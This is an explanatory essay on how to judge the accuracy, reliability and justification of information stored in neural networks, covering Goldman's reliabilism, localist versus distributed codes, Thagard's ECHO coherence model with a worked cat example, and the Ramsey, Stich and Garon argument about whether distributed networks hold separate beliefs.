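# Judging the epistemic quality of information held in distributed neural representations

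## What it means to judge information stored in a network

Much of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge, is about deciding which beliefs amount to knowledge, which are at least reasonable, and which nobody should hold. Epistemologists have mostly evaluated beliefs that a person could put into a sentence. For example, "The bridge is safe" is true or false, an engineer can give grounds for or against it, and anyone who accepts it can use it as a premise in further reasoning.

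A neural network, whether a brain or a computer model loosely based on one, consists of many simple units connected to each other. It holds information in the strengths of those connections and in passing patterns of activity over the units. Such a network can recognise faces or read English aloud, although nobody can point to a sentence inside it. In the 1980s, when artificial networks were small research models, philosophers began to worry about what this means for epistemology. The same worry applies to present-day language models, which are far larger but also store what they have learned in connection strengths.

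Judging the epistemic quality of information stored in a network means assessing whether it is accurate, whether a reliable process produced it, and whether it is justified.

### Beliefs, truth and Goldman's ratio

To believe something is to take a proposition to be true, where a proposition is what a sentence and its translations all express. Whether a belief is true depends on the world, while its justification depends on what makes it reasonable to hold, such as good reasons, a fit with other beliefs or a trustworthy source. A belief can have truth or justification without the other. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but few people would call it knowledge.

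The American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on the psychological process that produced it, such as perception, memory or a pattern of inference. According to Goldman's summary in Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman*, a belief is justified if that process is highly reliable and unjustified if it is not reliable enough. Before Goldman, many epistemologists had held that a belief's causal origin has no bearing on its justification, as Hatfield (1986) pointed out in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*. Hatfield compared Goldman's strategy to that of a scientist who checks her instruments before trusting the readings, with the knower's own way of forming beliefs as the instrument.

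Reliability in this sense is a ratio:

reliability = true beliefs that the process produces ÷ all beliefs that the process produces

Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman (2011), in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism*, illustrate reliability with the standard example of a process that produces 100 beliefs, 80 of them true, and is therefore 80 percent reliable. They leave open how reliable a process must be for justification or for knowledge. In the reliabilist account they describe, a person knows a proposition only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief came from a reliable process or method.

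The numerator and denominator of Goldman's ratio both count beliefs, and each belief has to be true or false. This is easy to overlook because with people we usually have a list of beliefs before we start counting. A process's usefulness and speed do not affect the ratio, though Hatfield notes that Goldman values power and speed as separate virtues. Accurate representations are also left out unless they are beliefs. In Hatfield's example from vision, psychologists call perception veridical when it represents shapes and colours accurately, so that circles appear circular. To believe that one is looking at a dinner plate, the perceiver also needs the concept of a plate and many background beliefs. Only the belief about the plate enters the ratio.

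The ratio also means little until someone states the range of cases it covers. Hatfield considers the habit of searching memory for information that coheres with a newly acquired belief. This habit promotes reliability in a person whose stored beliefs are mostly true and reduces it in a person whose stored beliefs are mostly false, so the habit has no fixed reliability of its own. Hatfield used this example against Goldman's hope that cognitive science could find basic mental processes and rate them one by one. His objection is weaker against the more modest project of rating a particular system over a particular range of cases, which is normally the aim of someone examining a neural network.

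### Where a network keeps its information

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it, a typical network has input units, output units and hidden units in between. Each unit has a numerical activation value, and each connection has a numerical weight, which can be positive or negative. A unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. It then usually adjusts the sum, for example by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1 or by setting it to zero unless it passes a threshold.

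Suppose a hidden unit receives connections from two input units with activations 1 and 0.5, over weights of 0.8 and −0.4. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the unit becomes active. If the second weight were −0.8, the sum would be 0.4 and the unit would stay inactive. The activation values of all the units at one moment form an activation pattern, which one can treat as a vector, or equivalently as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

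The weights of a realistic network come from training rather than being set by hand. In backpropagation, the most widely used method of supervised training, the weights start at random values. The trainer gives the network an example whose correct output is known, compares the network's output with the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the network may get the training examples right and, if training goes well, it also handles examples that were not used in training.

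An evaluator can examine a network's activation patterns or its weights. Activation patterns carry the information that is active while the network processes a particular input. The weights carry the information that remains afterwards, somewhat as a person still knows their telephone number while asleep. The weights dispose the network to produce a certain pattern when a certain face appears, but they do not contain a copy of that pattern. The same weights also contribute to the network's responses to other faces.

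(The division is not perfectly clean. Some networks have connections that feed earlier activity back in, and those can carry information from one moment to the next as activity, in a rudimentary short-term memory.)

So it matters whether someone is judging an activation pattern or the weights. One correct activation pattern is weak evidence about the weights, just as one right answer is weak evidence about a pupil. Reliability is a property of the network with those weights over a stated range of inputs, not of the training method. Hatfield compares human learners to a general-purpose machine, whose success depends on the program it runs, and the comparison fits networks fairly well. If backpropagation worked as designed on systematically wrong labels, it would produce a systematically wrong network.

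### One unit for each proposition, or a pattern for each

How much an observer can learn by inspecting a network's internals depends heavily on how the network encodes information. In a localist code, one unit represents one identifiable item, such as a concept or a proposition. In a distributed code, each item is represented by a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

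A toy network with four units keeps track of whether a house is locked up. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and the network accepts a proposition when the code for that proposition is present. Here are two ways of coding the same four propositions.

| Proposition | Localist code (units 1 to 4) | Distributed code (units 1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front door is locked | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
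| The back door is locked | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| The front window is locked | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| The back window is locked | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

An observer now sees that unit 1 is active, and knows nothing about the other three.

In the localist code, this is enough to establish that the network accepts that the front door is locked. Because the observer has a complete proposition, they can try the handle and record "true" or "false". After a hundred such checks, they can calculate Goldman's ratio from the counts, even without yet knowing why the network accepts each proposition or how well it would do in another house.

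The same observation is less informative in the distributed code. If the network accepts only one proposition at a time, observing unit 1 rules out the two window propositions and leaves the two door propositions, and observing unit 2 then shows which of those the network accepts. So the network contains all the information, but it is spread across units.

The problem is worse if the network can accept several propositions at once. This causes no trouble in the localist code, where each unit can be read separately. In the distributed code, "the front door is locked" and "the back window is locked" together turn on all four units, giving the pattern 1 1 1 1, but so do "the back door is locked" and "the front window is locked". Suppose the front door and the back window are locked and the other two are open. On the first reading, the network has two true beliefs, so its accuracy is 100 percent.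 On the second, it has two false beliefs, so its accuracy is 0. If we read the pattern as all four propositions, two are true and the accuracy is 50 percent. The scores differ only because we divided the same pattern into beliefs differently, and we cannot use the ratio to choose a division because we need a division to compute it.

This particular ambiguity comes from the choice of patterns, so it should not be given too much weight. With more units, an engineer could choose patterns whose combinations never coincide. But an engineer who designs a code also has its table, while someone who examines a trained network has only the activations and must work out the table, including what its rows are.

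In the toy code, unit 1 is active for both doors, unit 2 for both things at the front, unit 3 for both things at the back, and unit 4 for both windows. Each unit represents a simple feature, such as "door" or "front", rather than a claim. The code is therefore localist with respect to these features but distributed with respect to propositions. A description of a code as localist is incomplete unless it names the items being represented.

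Trained networks rarely dedicate a single unit to each category. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn English text into speech sounds, learned to distinguish consonants from vowels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each category corresponded to a characteristic pattern across all the hidden units rather than to a unit of its own. The encyclopedia describes such distributed codes as the natural product of the usual training methods.

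Distributed codes also have advantages. A distributed code still works fairly well when some of its units are damaged, and similarities between its patterns can carry information. In the table, the pattern for the front door shares a unit with the pattern for the back door and none with the pattern for the back window. In the localist code, all patterns are equally different from each other, and nothing about the firing of unit 1 shows that it concerns a door, so the observer in the easy case needed somebody to provide a list of labels.

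### Distributed, non-linguistic and hard to read

A code can be distributed, lack linguistic form, or be hard for humans to read. These three properties cause different problems, and any of them can occur without the others. People probably treat them as one because many networks seem to have all three.

Linguistic form here means only the form of a sentence or proposition, which someone can assert, deny and use as a premise.

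Stephen Downes writes in *TNP 5. Distributed Representation* (Stephen's Web) that symbols in a traditional representational system stand for individuals and their properties, and that the content of a complex representation comes from its symbols and how they combine.

A distributed code can represent sentences. The toy network's patterns already did so, but a less trivial example comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In 1990 he showed how to construct distributed patterns for expressions such as "John loves Mary" that contain no explicit representation of "John", "loves" or "Mary". The philosopher Tim van Gelder had proposed a test for sentence-like representation, which requires that producing the whole also produce its parts, as writing "John loves Mary" produces the three words. Smolensky's patterns fail that test, but one can still extract the parts from them.

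Researchers have long disputed whether human thought needs representations that pass the test. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that any workable network account of human cognition must implement a language of thought, an inner code with sentence-like structure. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991), Lormand tried to defend their argument against several critics. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute. If decoding a pattern yields "John loves Mary", the evaluator can check whether he does, even if no separate part of the pattern represents John.

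A localist unit need not stand for a proposition. The stock example of a localist unit is the imaginary grandmother neuron, which fires whenever a person thinks of her grandmother, but "grandmother" is neither true nor false. The same holds for an input unit that registers the brightness of one pixel. An observer can use its value to write a sentence about the pixel, but that sentence comes from the observer, not the unit.

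Legibility is a separate matter because it depends on what the reader knows. A letter in cipher is made of ordinary sentences, but a reader needs the key to understand them. A localist network whose builder has lost the list of labels is as opaque as any other, while the distributed code for the locked house is easy to read for anyone who has the table. No one could interpret NETtalk's hidden units until researchers analysed them.

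These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If a network is merely hard to read, better decoding will help. If its information has no linguistic form, even perfect decoding could turn up nothing to mark true or false. Guarini and colleagues mention a dog that knows how to swim without any propositional knowledge of the physics. A complete account of the dog's brain might explain exactly how it stays afloat without including any belief about buoyancy. Distribution creates a third problem because it can make one item hard to tell from another, even when every item is a proposition.

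### The problem that Thagard raised

In chapter 15 of *Epistemology and Cognition*, Goldman discussed how the acceptance and rejection of beliefs might be understood in terms of winner-take-all networks, in which rival units inhibit each other until only one is active. In a short paper, *Connectionism and epistemology*, Paul Thagard (1989) answered some of Goldman's questions using his own model of explanatory coherence, a program called ECHO that gives each proposition its own unit. At the end of the paper, he turned to what his abstract calls "problems for Goldman's general epistemological project", which arise when networks use distributed representations instead.

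The abstract does not name the problems or mention linguistic form, but the ratio suggests at least one problem. Goldman's evaluator needs the share of true beliefs among the beliefs that a process produces, and only things with linguistic form can be true or false. A distributed network has weights and activation patterns, neither of which is a list of propositions, so the evaluator has no propositions to count as true or false.

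Critics of connectionism, which models the mind with such networks, have made a similar complaint. As Downes reports it on Stephen's Web (2009), a proposition is true or false depending on whether what it asserts is the case, but there is no way to evaluate connections to determine whether their content corresponds to the facts. Downes generally answered objections that a network cannot have something in one of two ways. If the missing thing was a piece of knowledge, he denied that anyone has it, and if it was a skill, he explained how a network could acquire it. Truth seemed to him to be neither, so he discussed it separately.

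This argument does not establish that evaluation is impossible. Weights and patterns do not come as a list of propositions, but propositions can sometimes be recovered from them, as Smolensky's patterns show. The lack of such a list also does not show that the network has no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, a paper on what networks imply for everyday talk of belief, accepts that quantum theory fails to vindicate the everyday picture of middle-sized objects, but denies that this shows there are no tables or chairs. It may still be possible to evaluate something that has no truth value, since a map or an image can be more or less accurate without being a sentence.

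What survives is a demand for extra work. With a person or a localist network, the evaluator can start from a list of beliefs. With a distributed network, someone has to establish that there is such a list, or find something else to measure. That leaves an evaluator with a series of questions, and it makes sense to begin with the case where most of them are easy:

1. If every proposition has its own unit, how far does that get the evaluator, and what remains open even then?
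2. Does a distributed network hold separate beliefs at all, which it could gain or lose one at a time?
3. Can an observer tell from the activation patterns which statements the network treats as true, and check those against the facts?
4. Where there are no sentences to check, what could accuracy and reliability consist in, and how would one measure them?
5. What does a piece of information in the network rest on? A correct output may have a poor basis, the basis being the information that actually produces and sustains it.
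6. Could one rewrite a distributed code so that each unit stands for one concept, and would judgements about the rewritten version hold for the original network?

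## Judging a network with one unit per proposition

The simplest winner-take-all network has two units, which stand for rival propositions, joined by a link with a negative weight. Each unit lowers the other's activation in proportion to its own. If the rest of the network gives one unit slightly more input, that unit inhibits its rival more strongly, the rival inhibits it less in return, and the difference grows until one is highly active and the other is not. The same happens in a larger pool where every unit inhibits every other.

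Goldman used these networks to discuss acceptance and uncertainty. Anyone who evaluates psychological processes needs some idea of what it means to accept a proposition, reject it or be unsure about it in a mind made of units and links. In a winner-take-all network, acceptance might mean that the proposition's unit wins, and rejection that it loses. Uncertainty is harder to define this way. It could be the period before one unit wins, but a network that always produces a winner may produce one on very little evidence. Winning also doesn't show that accepting the proposition is justified, since a unit can win merely because it started out more active.

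The units in Thagard's ECHO also compete, but they get their input from explanatory relations between propositions. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) sets out the theory behind the program. In this theory, a hypothesis is acceptable if it coheres better overall than its competitors, and it gains coherence mainly by explaining things.

### How ECHO turns explanations into links

ECHO needs a person to enter the propositions, to mark which of them report observations, and to state what explains or contradicts what. The program then links the units for these propositions according to seven principles. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised list, with a separate principle for competition:

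| Principle | What it says | What ECHO does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry | If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and likewise for incoherence | Gives every link the same weight in both directions |
| Explanation | Hypotheses cohere with what they explain and with their partners in the same explanation, but less so the more partners the explanation needs | Adds excitatory links, with lower weights for explanations that use more hypotheses |
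| Analogy | Analogous hypotheses cohere if they explain analogous things | Adds excitatory links |
| Data priority | Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own | Links them to a special evidence unit whose activation is always 1 |
| Contradiction | Contradictory propositions incohere | Adds an inhibitory link |
| Competition | Two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless they are explanatorily connected | Adds an inhibitory link |
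| Acceptability | A proposition's acceptability depends on its coherence with all the others | Updates each unit's activation from the units linked to it |

The explanation principle creates most of the links. Explaining evidence requires more than logically implying it, because if a hypothesis implies some evidence, so does that hypothesis combined with any irrelevant claim. Thagard imagines a scientist telling a conference that general relativity and today's baseball scores together explain the motion of the planets. ECHO cannot detect such irrelevant claims, so the person who enters the explanations has to leave them out.

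Data priority gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, but ECHO can still reject a report that coheres only with unacceptable propositions. The competition principle applies even to explanations that could both be true. A meteorite impact and a fall in sea level might each have helped to kill the dinosaurs, but scientists generally treat them as competing explanations, and ECHO does the same.

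ECHO places inhibitory links only between specific rival propositions, so the network can accept more than one proposition at once. In a model of the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, one Ptolemaic proposition is that the Earth is at the centre of the heavenly sphere, and another is that the sun circles the Earth once a year. Both contradict Copernicus's claim that the sun is immobile at the centre of the universe, but not each other, so they can be accepted or rejected together.

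With the links in place, ECHO updates all the units at the same time, cycle after cycle. For each unit it first computes the net input, which is the usual weighted sum of the activations of the units linked to it, and then the new activation:

new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 − old activation), if the net input is positive

new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × (old activation + 1), otherwise

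Decay pulls a unit's activation towards zero unless the unit's input counteracts it. The last factor in each formula makes the changes smaller as the activation approaches its maximum of 1 or minimum of −1. The network has settled when the activations stop changing. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) then counts a proposition as accepted if its unit's activation is above a threshold, such as 0, and as rejected otherwise.

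### A worked example

Suppose someone wants to know where the cat was last night, and enters four propositions:

- E1: The cat's bed was empty all night.
- E2: Something licked the butter in the kitchen.
- H1: The cat spent the night in the kitchen.
- H2: The cat spent the night outdoors.

H1 explains both observations, H2 explains only the empty bed, and H1 contradicts H2. ECHO therefore has three excitatory links between hypotheses and evidence, one inhibitory link between the hypotheses, and two links from the special evidence unit to E1 and E2. Thagard's default weights are 0.04 for excitation and −0.06 for inhibition, with a decay of 0.05. In this example, the two links from the special evidence unit have a weight of 0.05, and all four propositions start with an activation of 0.01.

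In the first cycle, H1 gets 0.0004 from each observation and −0.0006 from H2, for a net input of 0.0002. Its new activation is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.0002 × 0.99, or about 0.0097. H2 has support from one fewer observation, so its activation drops to about 0.0093. E1 and E2 rise to about 0.06 because the special evidence unit has an activation of 1 from the start. This increase affects the hypotheses only in the second cycle.

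| Unit | Start | After 2 cycles | After 20 cycles | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 (empty bed) | 0.01 | 0.1045 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| E2 (licked butter) | 0.01 | 0.1038 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| H1 (kitchen) | 0.01 | 0.0134 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| H2 (outdoors) | 0.01 | 0.0106 | 0.07 | −0.15 |

H2's activation rises for about 20 cycles because H2 does explain the empty bed. By then H1 is active enough to push H2 down, and H2 falls below zero after about 45 cycles.

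An evaluator can check, unit by unit, what supports each claim and what competes with it. In the settled network, each observation contributes about 0.023 to the net input of H1. H2 contributes another 0.009 because its activation and its link to H1 are both negative, and their product is positive. The rejection of H2 therefore supports H1. H2 gets 0.023 from the empty bed and −0.031 from H1, which is why ECHO rejects it.

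The evaluator has to find out from other sources whether the claims are true. Suppose a neighbour's doorbell camera shows the cat outdoors all night, and it turns out that the dog licked the butter. ECHO accepted E1, E2 and H1, and two of these are true, so Goldman's ratio for this run is 2/3. The ratio does not count ECHO's mistaken rejection of H2, because rejecting H2 is not the same as accepting its negation, which would need its own unit. To estimate ECHO's reliability, the evaluator would repeat the exercise on many such puzzles.

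The example also shows that competition in ECHO does not always produce one winner. If nobody had touched the butter, H1 and H2 would have identical links, and both would settle at about 0.19. With a threshold of 0, ECHO would accept both, even though they contradict each other. With a threshold of 0.3, which would also be reasonable, it would accept neither and count as undecided. Schank and Ranney's *Modeling an Experimental Study of Explanatory Coherence* describes the size of excitation relative to inhibition as the system's tolerance, since a tolerant network may accept several competing hypotheses.

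### How ECHO compares with history and with people

Thagard applied ECHO to several scientific disputes, including the one between Lavoisier and the phlogiston theorists. The phlogiston theorists held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, while Lavoisier held that they take up oxygen. The network settled in favor of Lavoisier's theory. The Copernicus model has 143 propositions and 214 pairs of competing hypotheses, far more than the cat example. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that every ECHO network up to 1997 settled in fewer than 200 cycles, including some with more than 150 propositions.

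ECHO's agreement with the outcomes of historical disputes is fairly weak evidence that it reasons well. The people who encoded these disputes knew which side had won, and much of the input came from the winner's own argument. For example, a network that encodes Darwin's argument against creationism will probably not favour creationism.

Schank and Ranney avoided this problem by testing ECHO against 48 people on made-up controversies. In one of their texts, Sue thinks a particle is a "zipton" and Amy thinks it is a "blinkon", and each hypothesis explains some of the observations. The participants rated their belief in each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the ratings with ECHO's activations. In one comparison, some participants got an extra observation that makes ECHO activate the other hypothesis more strongly.

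The participants often treated competing hypotheses as compatible. They also assumed that higher-level claims such as "physicists think ziptons are rather common" had some backing, although the text offered no evidence for them. Schank and Ranney could model this assumption by giving such claims part of the data priority that ECHO normally reserves for evidence. They concluded that ECHO still has potential as a model of human reasoning. I think this is qualified support at best, because ECHO had to be adjusted after the ratings were in and so did not predict them. Even a perfect match would show only that ECHO reasons as people do, not that it reasons reliably.

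### Objections to judging by coherence

Critics often complain that ECHO's modeller supplies everything by hand, but this complaint has less force against the weights. Thagard ran most of his major examples about 1,000 times with excitation, inhibition and decay between 0.01 and 0.1, and ECHO performed well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition. He then used one set of default values for every case, so he could not tune the weights to get the verdict he wanted.

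The result depends on which propositions and explanations the modeller includes. Suppose a second person argues that mice come into the kitchen whenever the cat is outdoors, so H2 explains the licked butter too. This adds one link, and now both hypotheses settle at about 0.36. ECHO has no way to test whether the extra explanation is a good one. Thagard replies that the theory applies to explanations that scientists have actually proposed, which limits the modeller's freedom, but the modeller must still decide what was proposed. Two people who disagree can at least compare their lists and find the entry that changes the result. Building the network by hand also gives the evaluator labelled units to judge, which is why later researchers have tried to learn units with a single meaning from trained networks.

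An older objection is that justification by coherence is circular, because P is acceptable because of Q and Q because of P. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that ECHO evaluates all the propositions simultaneously, computing each activation from the previous activations of the others, so no proposition has to come first. This shows that a program can compute mutual support without an endless regress, but not that mutually supporting claims are likely to be true, since the claims in a novel can also support one another.

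Thagard and Verbeurgt say that a theory of justification would have a serious problem if it treated all propositions alike. ECHO favours reports of observation and experiment, though it may still reject them. They argue that because observation involves causal contact with the world, we can have some confidence that the hypotheses ECHO accepts also correspond to the world. They defend the existence of a mind-independent world as the best explanation of why, for example, scientists can replicate each other's experiments.

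That last argument is an appeal to explanatory coherence, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that coherence leads to truth. The appeal to observation is better, but it makes ECHO only as reliable as its input. ECHO treats a proposition as evidence because somebody marked it as such. If the cat's owner misremembers the empty bed, E1 still gets its link to the special evidence unit. Hatfield's habit of searching memory for coherent information had the same weakness. An evaluator therefore has to check the observations separately and measure ECHO's reliability on cases with known answers, rather than infer it from coherence.

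The third objection is that probability theory already does this job. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose the cat spends 90 percent of nights outdoors and 10 percent in the kitchen. Something licks the butter on half of the kitchen nights and on 10 percent of the outdoor nights. If the butter has been licked, the probability that the cat was in the kitchen is 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 36 percent. The empty bed makes no difference, since the bed is empty either way. ECHO rated the kitchen higher because its input included nothing about the cat's habits. One could add "the cat usually goes out at night" as a claim that explains H2, but someone would still have to decide how much support that claim deserves. Probabilities also have a clearer meaning than activations. If a system assigns 36 percent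 to many claims, about 36 percent of them should turn out true, but an activation of 0.52 doesn't imply any particular success rate.

The probabilities needed for a probabilistic network are hard to obtain. Thagard compared ECHO with the probabilistic networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable needs a probability for every combination of its direct causes. If four hypotheses together explain one proposition, Pearl's method needs 32 conditional probabilities. For the Copernicus model, Thagard counted 45,348, and he could derive only 469 of them directly from ECHO's links. Pearl's networks also cannot contain loops, but ECHO has many because propositions in an explanation support each other. Removing the loops by merging hypotheses into larger variables could require a single variable with 2^80 values.

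Thagard concludes that ECHO is a computationally efficient approximation to probabilistic reasoning. His figures show that nobody could fill in a direct translation of the Copernicus model by hand. But they measure the work of reproducing ECHO's own structure, including its mutual support, and someone modeling the astronomy probabilistically could choose a simpler structure. Thagard allows that there may be more efficient ways to merge the hypotheses. The probabilistic network seems clearly preferable where good frequencies are available, as they might be for the cat. For a dispute like the one over Copernicus, it is hard to see where most of the probabilities would come from. With either kind of network, the evaluator has a list of propositions to check.

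### One score for the whole network

The evaluator can score an entire network as well as individual claims. The score is the sum, over all links, of each link's weight multiplied by the activations of the two units it connects. Connectionists call this sum the network's harmony or goodness-of-fit. In the cat example, counting each link once, harmony rises from about 0.01 after two cycles to about 0.083 when the network has settled. A link raises harmony if it connects two accepted propositions that cohere, or if it is inhibitory and connects an accepted proposition to a rejected one.

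Thagard and Verbeurgt generalise this idea so that it no longer depends on a neural network. They treat each coherence relation as a constraint, which is satisfied if both propositions are accepted or both rejected, and each incoherence relation as a constraint that requires accepting exactly one. The most coherent division of the propositions is the one with the greatest total weight of satisfied constraints. If we count the two evidence links as constraints too, the total available in the cat example is 0.28. With both observations accepted, there are four options:

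| Hypotheses accepted | Weight of satisfied constraints |
| --- | --- |
| H1 only | 0.24 |
| H1 and H2 | 0.22 |
| H2 only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

None of the divisions that reject an observation does better than 0.24, so ECHO found the best one here. It isn't guaranteed to in general. With 100 propositions there are more than 10^30 divisions, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds the best answer. They also tried a method that guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the maximum weight, and apart from ties it gave the same results as the connectionist programs they tested.

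We can infer little about the parts of a network from a high score for the whole. In the table, accepting two contradictory hypotheses scores higher than accepting H2 alone. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that neither harmony nor the share of constraint weight satisfied defines the coherence of a subset of the propositions, such as Darwin's theory within the debate with creationism. As a rough substitute, they suggest averaging the activations of the propositions in the subset. This works in ECHO because each proposition has its own unit.

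One can calculate harmony the same way in a distributed network, but the links no longer connect claims. Krieger (1993), in *Connectionism, Naturalized Epistemology, and Eliminative Materialism*, describes a network that learns to recognise dogs, cats and bagels, and stores what it needs for all three in the same weights. No single term in such a network's harmony sum represents the relation between any two of these categories.

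The four-unit code for the locked house shows that harmony can be the same whether two claims cohere or incohere. If the link between units 1 and 2 and the link between units 3 and 4 each have a weight of 0.3, and the other four links each have a weight of −0.1, then harmony with all four units on is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whichever claims the pattern represents. The pattern could mean that the front door and the back window are locked, or that the back door and the front window are. On the first reading, units 1 and 2 carry one claim and units 3 and 4 the other, so the links between the claims add up to −0.4 and the claims incohere. On the second, units 1 and 3 carry one claim and units 2 and 4 the other, so the links between the claims add up to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the claims cohere.

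Even in a distributed network, an evaluator can split harmony into contributions from particular claims if the patterns for separate claims add together. But the evaluator must first know which pattern belongs to which claim, and a trained network may not have separate claims to assign patterns to.

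## Checking whether a distributed network holds separate beliefs

Judging the claims in a distributed network requires first finding out whether it holds separate claims. This means looking for functional discreteness. A belief is functionally discrete if its owner can gain, lose or use it separately from other beliefs. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

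An evaluator can count beliefs only if they are discrete. The same pattern in the locked-house network scored 0, 50 or 100 percent, depending on how we divided it. Discreteness also matters for explaining an answer. In another of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he concludes the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which he used. If the hotel turns out to be open, the evaluator will want to know whether Clouseau relied on his belief about it. Finally, anyone who finds a false belief will want to correct it without disturbing the true ones.

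Human beliefs aren't perfectly discrete either. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators. Frances Egan points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. Corbi argues in *Classical and Connectionist Models* (1993) that a large enough change in a person's background beliefs and skills would alter the content of each belief, so beliefs are discrete only to a degree. It would therefore be unfair to demand that a network change one belief with no side effects, but the side effects should be limited and make sense.

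### Two small networks and one extra proposition

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify statements about animals as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs code the animal and the other eight code the property, so "Dogs have fur" is coded as 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". The table shows the 16 statements in the training set, with a dash for combinations that were not in it.

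| | Fur (00001111) | Paws (00110011) | Fleas (00111111) | Legs (00111100) | Scales (00110000) | Fins (00001100) | Gills (00000011) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs (11000011) | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats (11001100) | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish (11110000) | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

Training by backpropagation stopped when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true statement and less than 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two new statements, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

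With every input connected to every hidden unit, such a network has 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to the sums of the hidden and output units. None of these 73 numbers is specific to one statement. The first input unit, for example, is active for all 16 statements, because the codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 1. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes this superposed storage as laying the information needed for one pattern over the information needed for others.

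In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model that Ramsey and colleagues compare with distributed networks, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else. It also makes sense to ask whether a particular search of memory activated that node.

The researchers then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". They found that the two networks' weights and biases differed in many places, and that these differences did not correspond to the added proposition. In their view, it is senseless to ask which part of Network B encodes "Fish have eggs", or whether that information played a role in a particular answer.

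The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Backpropagation normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same 16 statements could also end up with different weights throughout. Ramsey and colleagues don't report comparing two such networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the extra statement. Their argument has to rest mainly on the superposed storage inside each network.

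### From superposed storage to no beliefs

The argument from these networks to the nonexistence of beliefs has five steps:

1. In everyday psychology, a belief is a separate state with its own content, and it can cause an action or an inference while other beliefs stay idle.
2. In a network like Network A, no separate part represents any single proposition.
3. So it makes no sense to credit one of the network's answers to its representation of a particular proposition.
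4. If human memory works like Network A, people have nothing that fits the everyday description of a belief.
5. The mismatch is so large that we should conclude that there are no beliefs, rather than that we were wrong about what beliefs are like.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether human memory works this way. They also restrict the conclusion to networks that distribute their information widely, have hidden units with no obvious meaning, and model thought itself rather than the underlying hardware.

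Step 5 depends on a comparison with the history of science. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody inferred that Ptolemy's planets did not exist. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart and consider it a matter of judgment. An evaluator can leave step 5 undecided, because the practical problem starts at step 3. If no answer depends on one piece of stored information rather than another, it doesn't help much to call the pieces beliefs.

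Their second argument concerns what believers have in common. Indefinitely many networks, each with different weights, could store the information that dogs have fur. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but the networks seem to share no feature that a network theorist could describe. If so, an evaluator who had worked out how one network stores a fact would have to start again with the next.

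That conclusion was probably too pessimistic, since networks with different weights can have similar activation patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell found strong similarities between the activation patterns of differently structured networks that had learned the same task. Comparing weights is therefore a poor way to find features that networks have in common, though similar activation patterns don't show that the networks share separate beliefs.

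### Where separate beliefs might be

Critics of step 2 have suggested that the separate states exist but are hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might have a hidden scheme of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they reply that critics must show that such a scheme is likely. Researchers can still investigate the question, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activation patterns.

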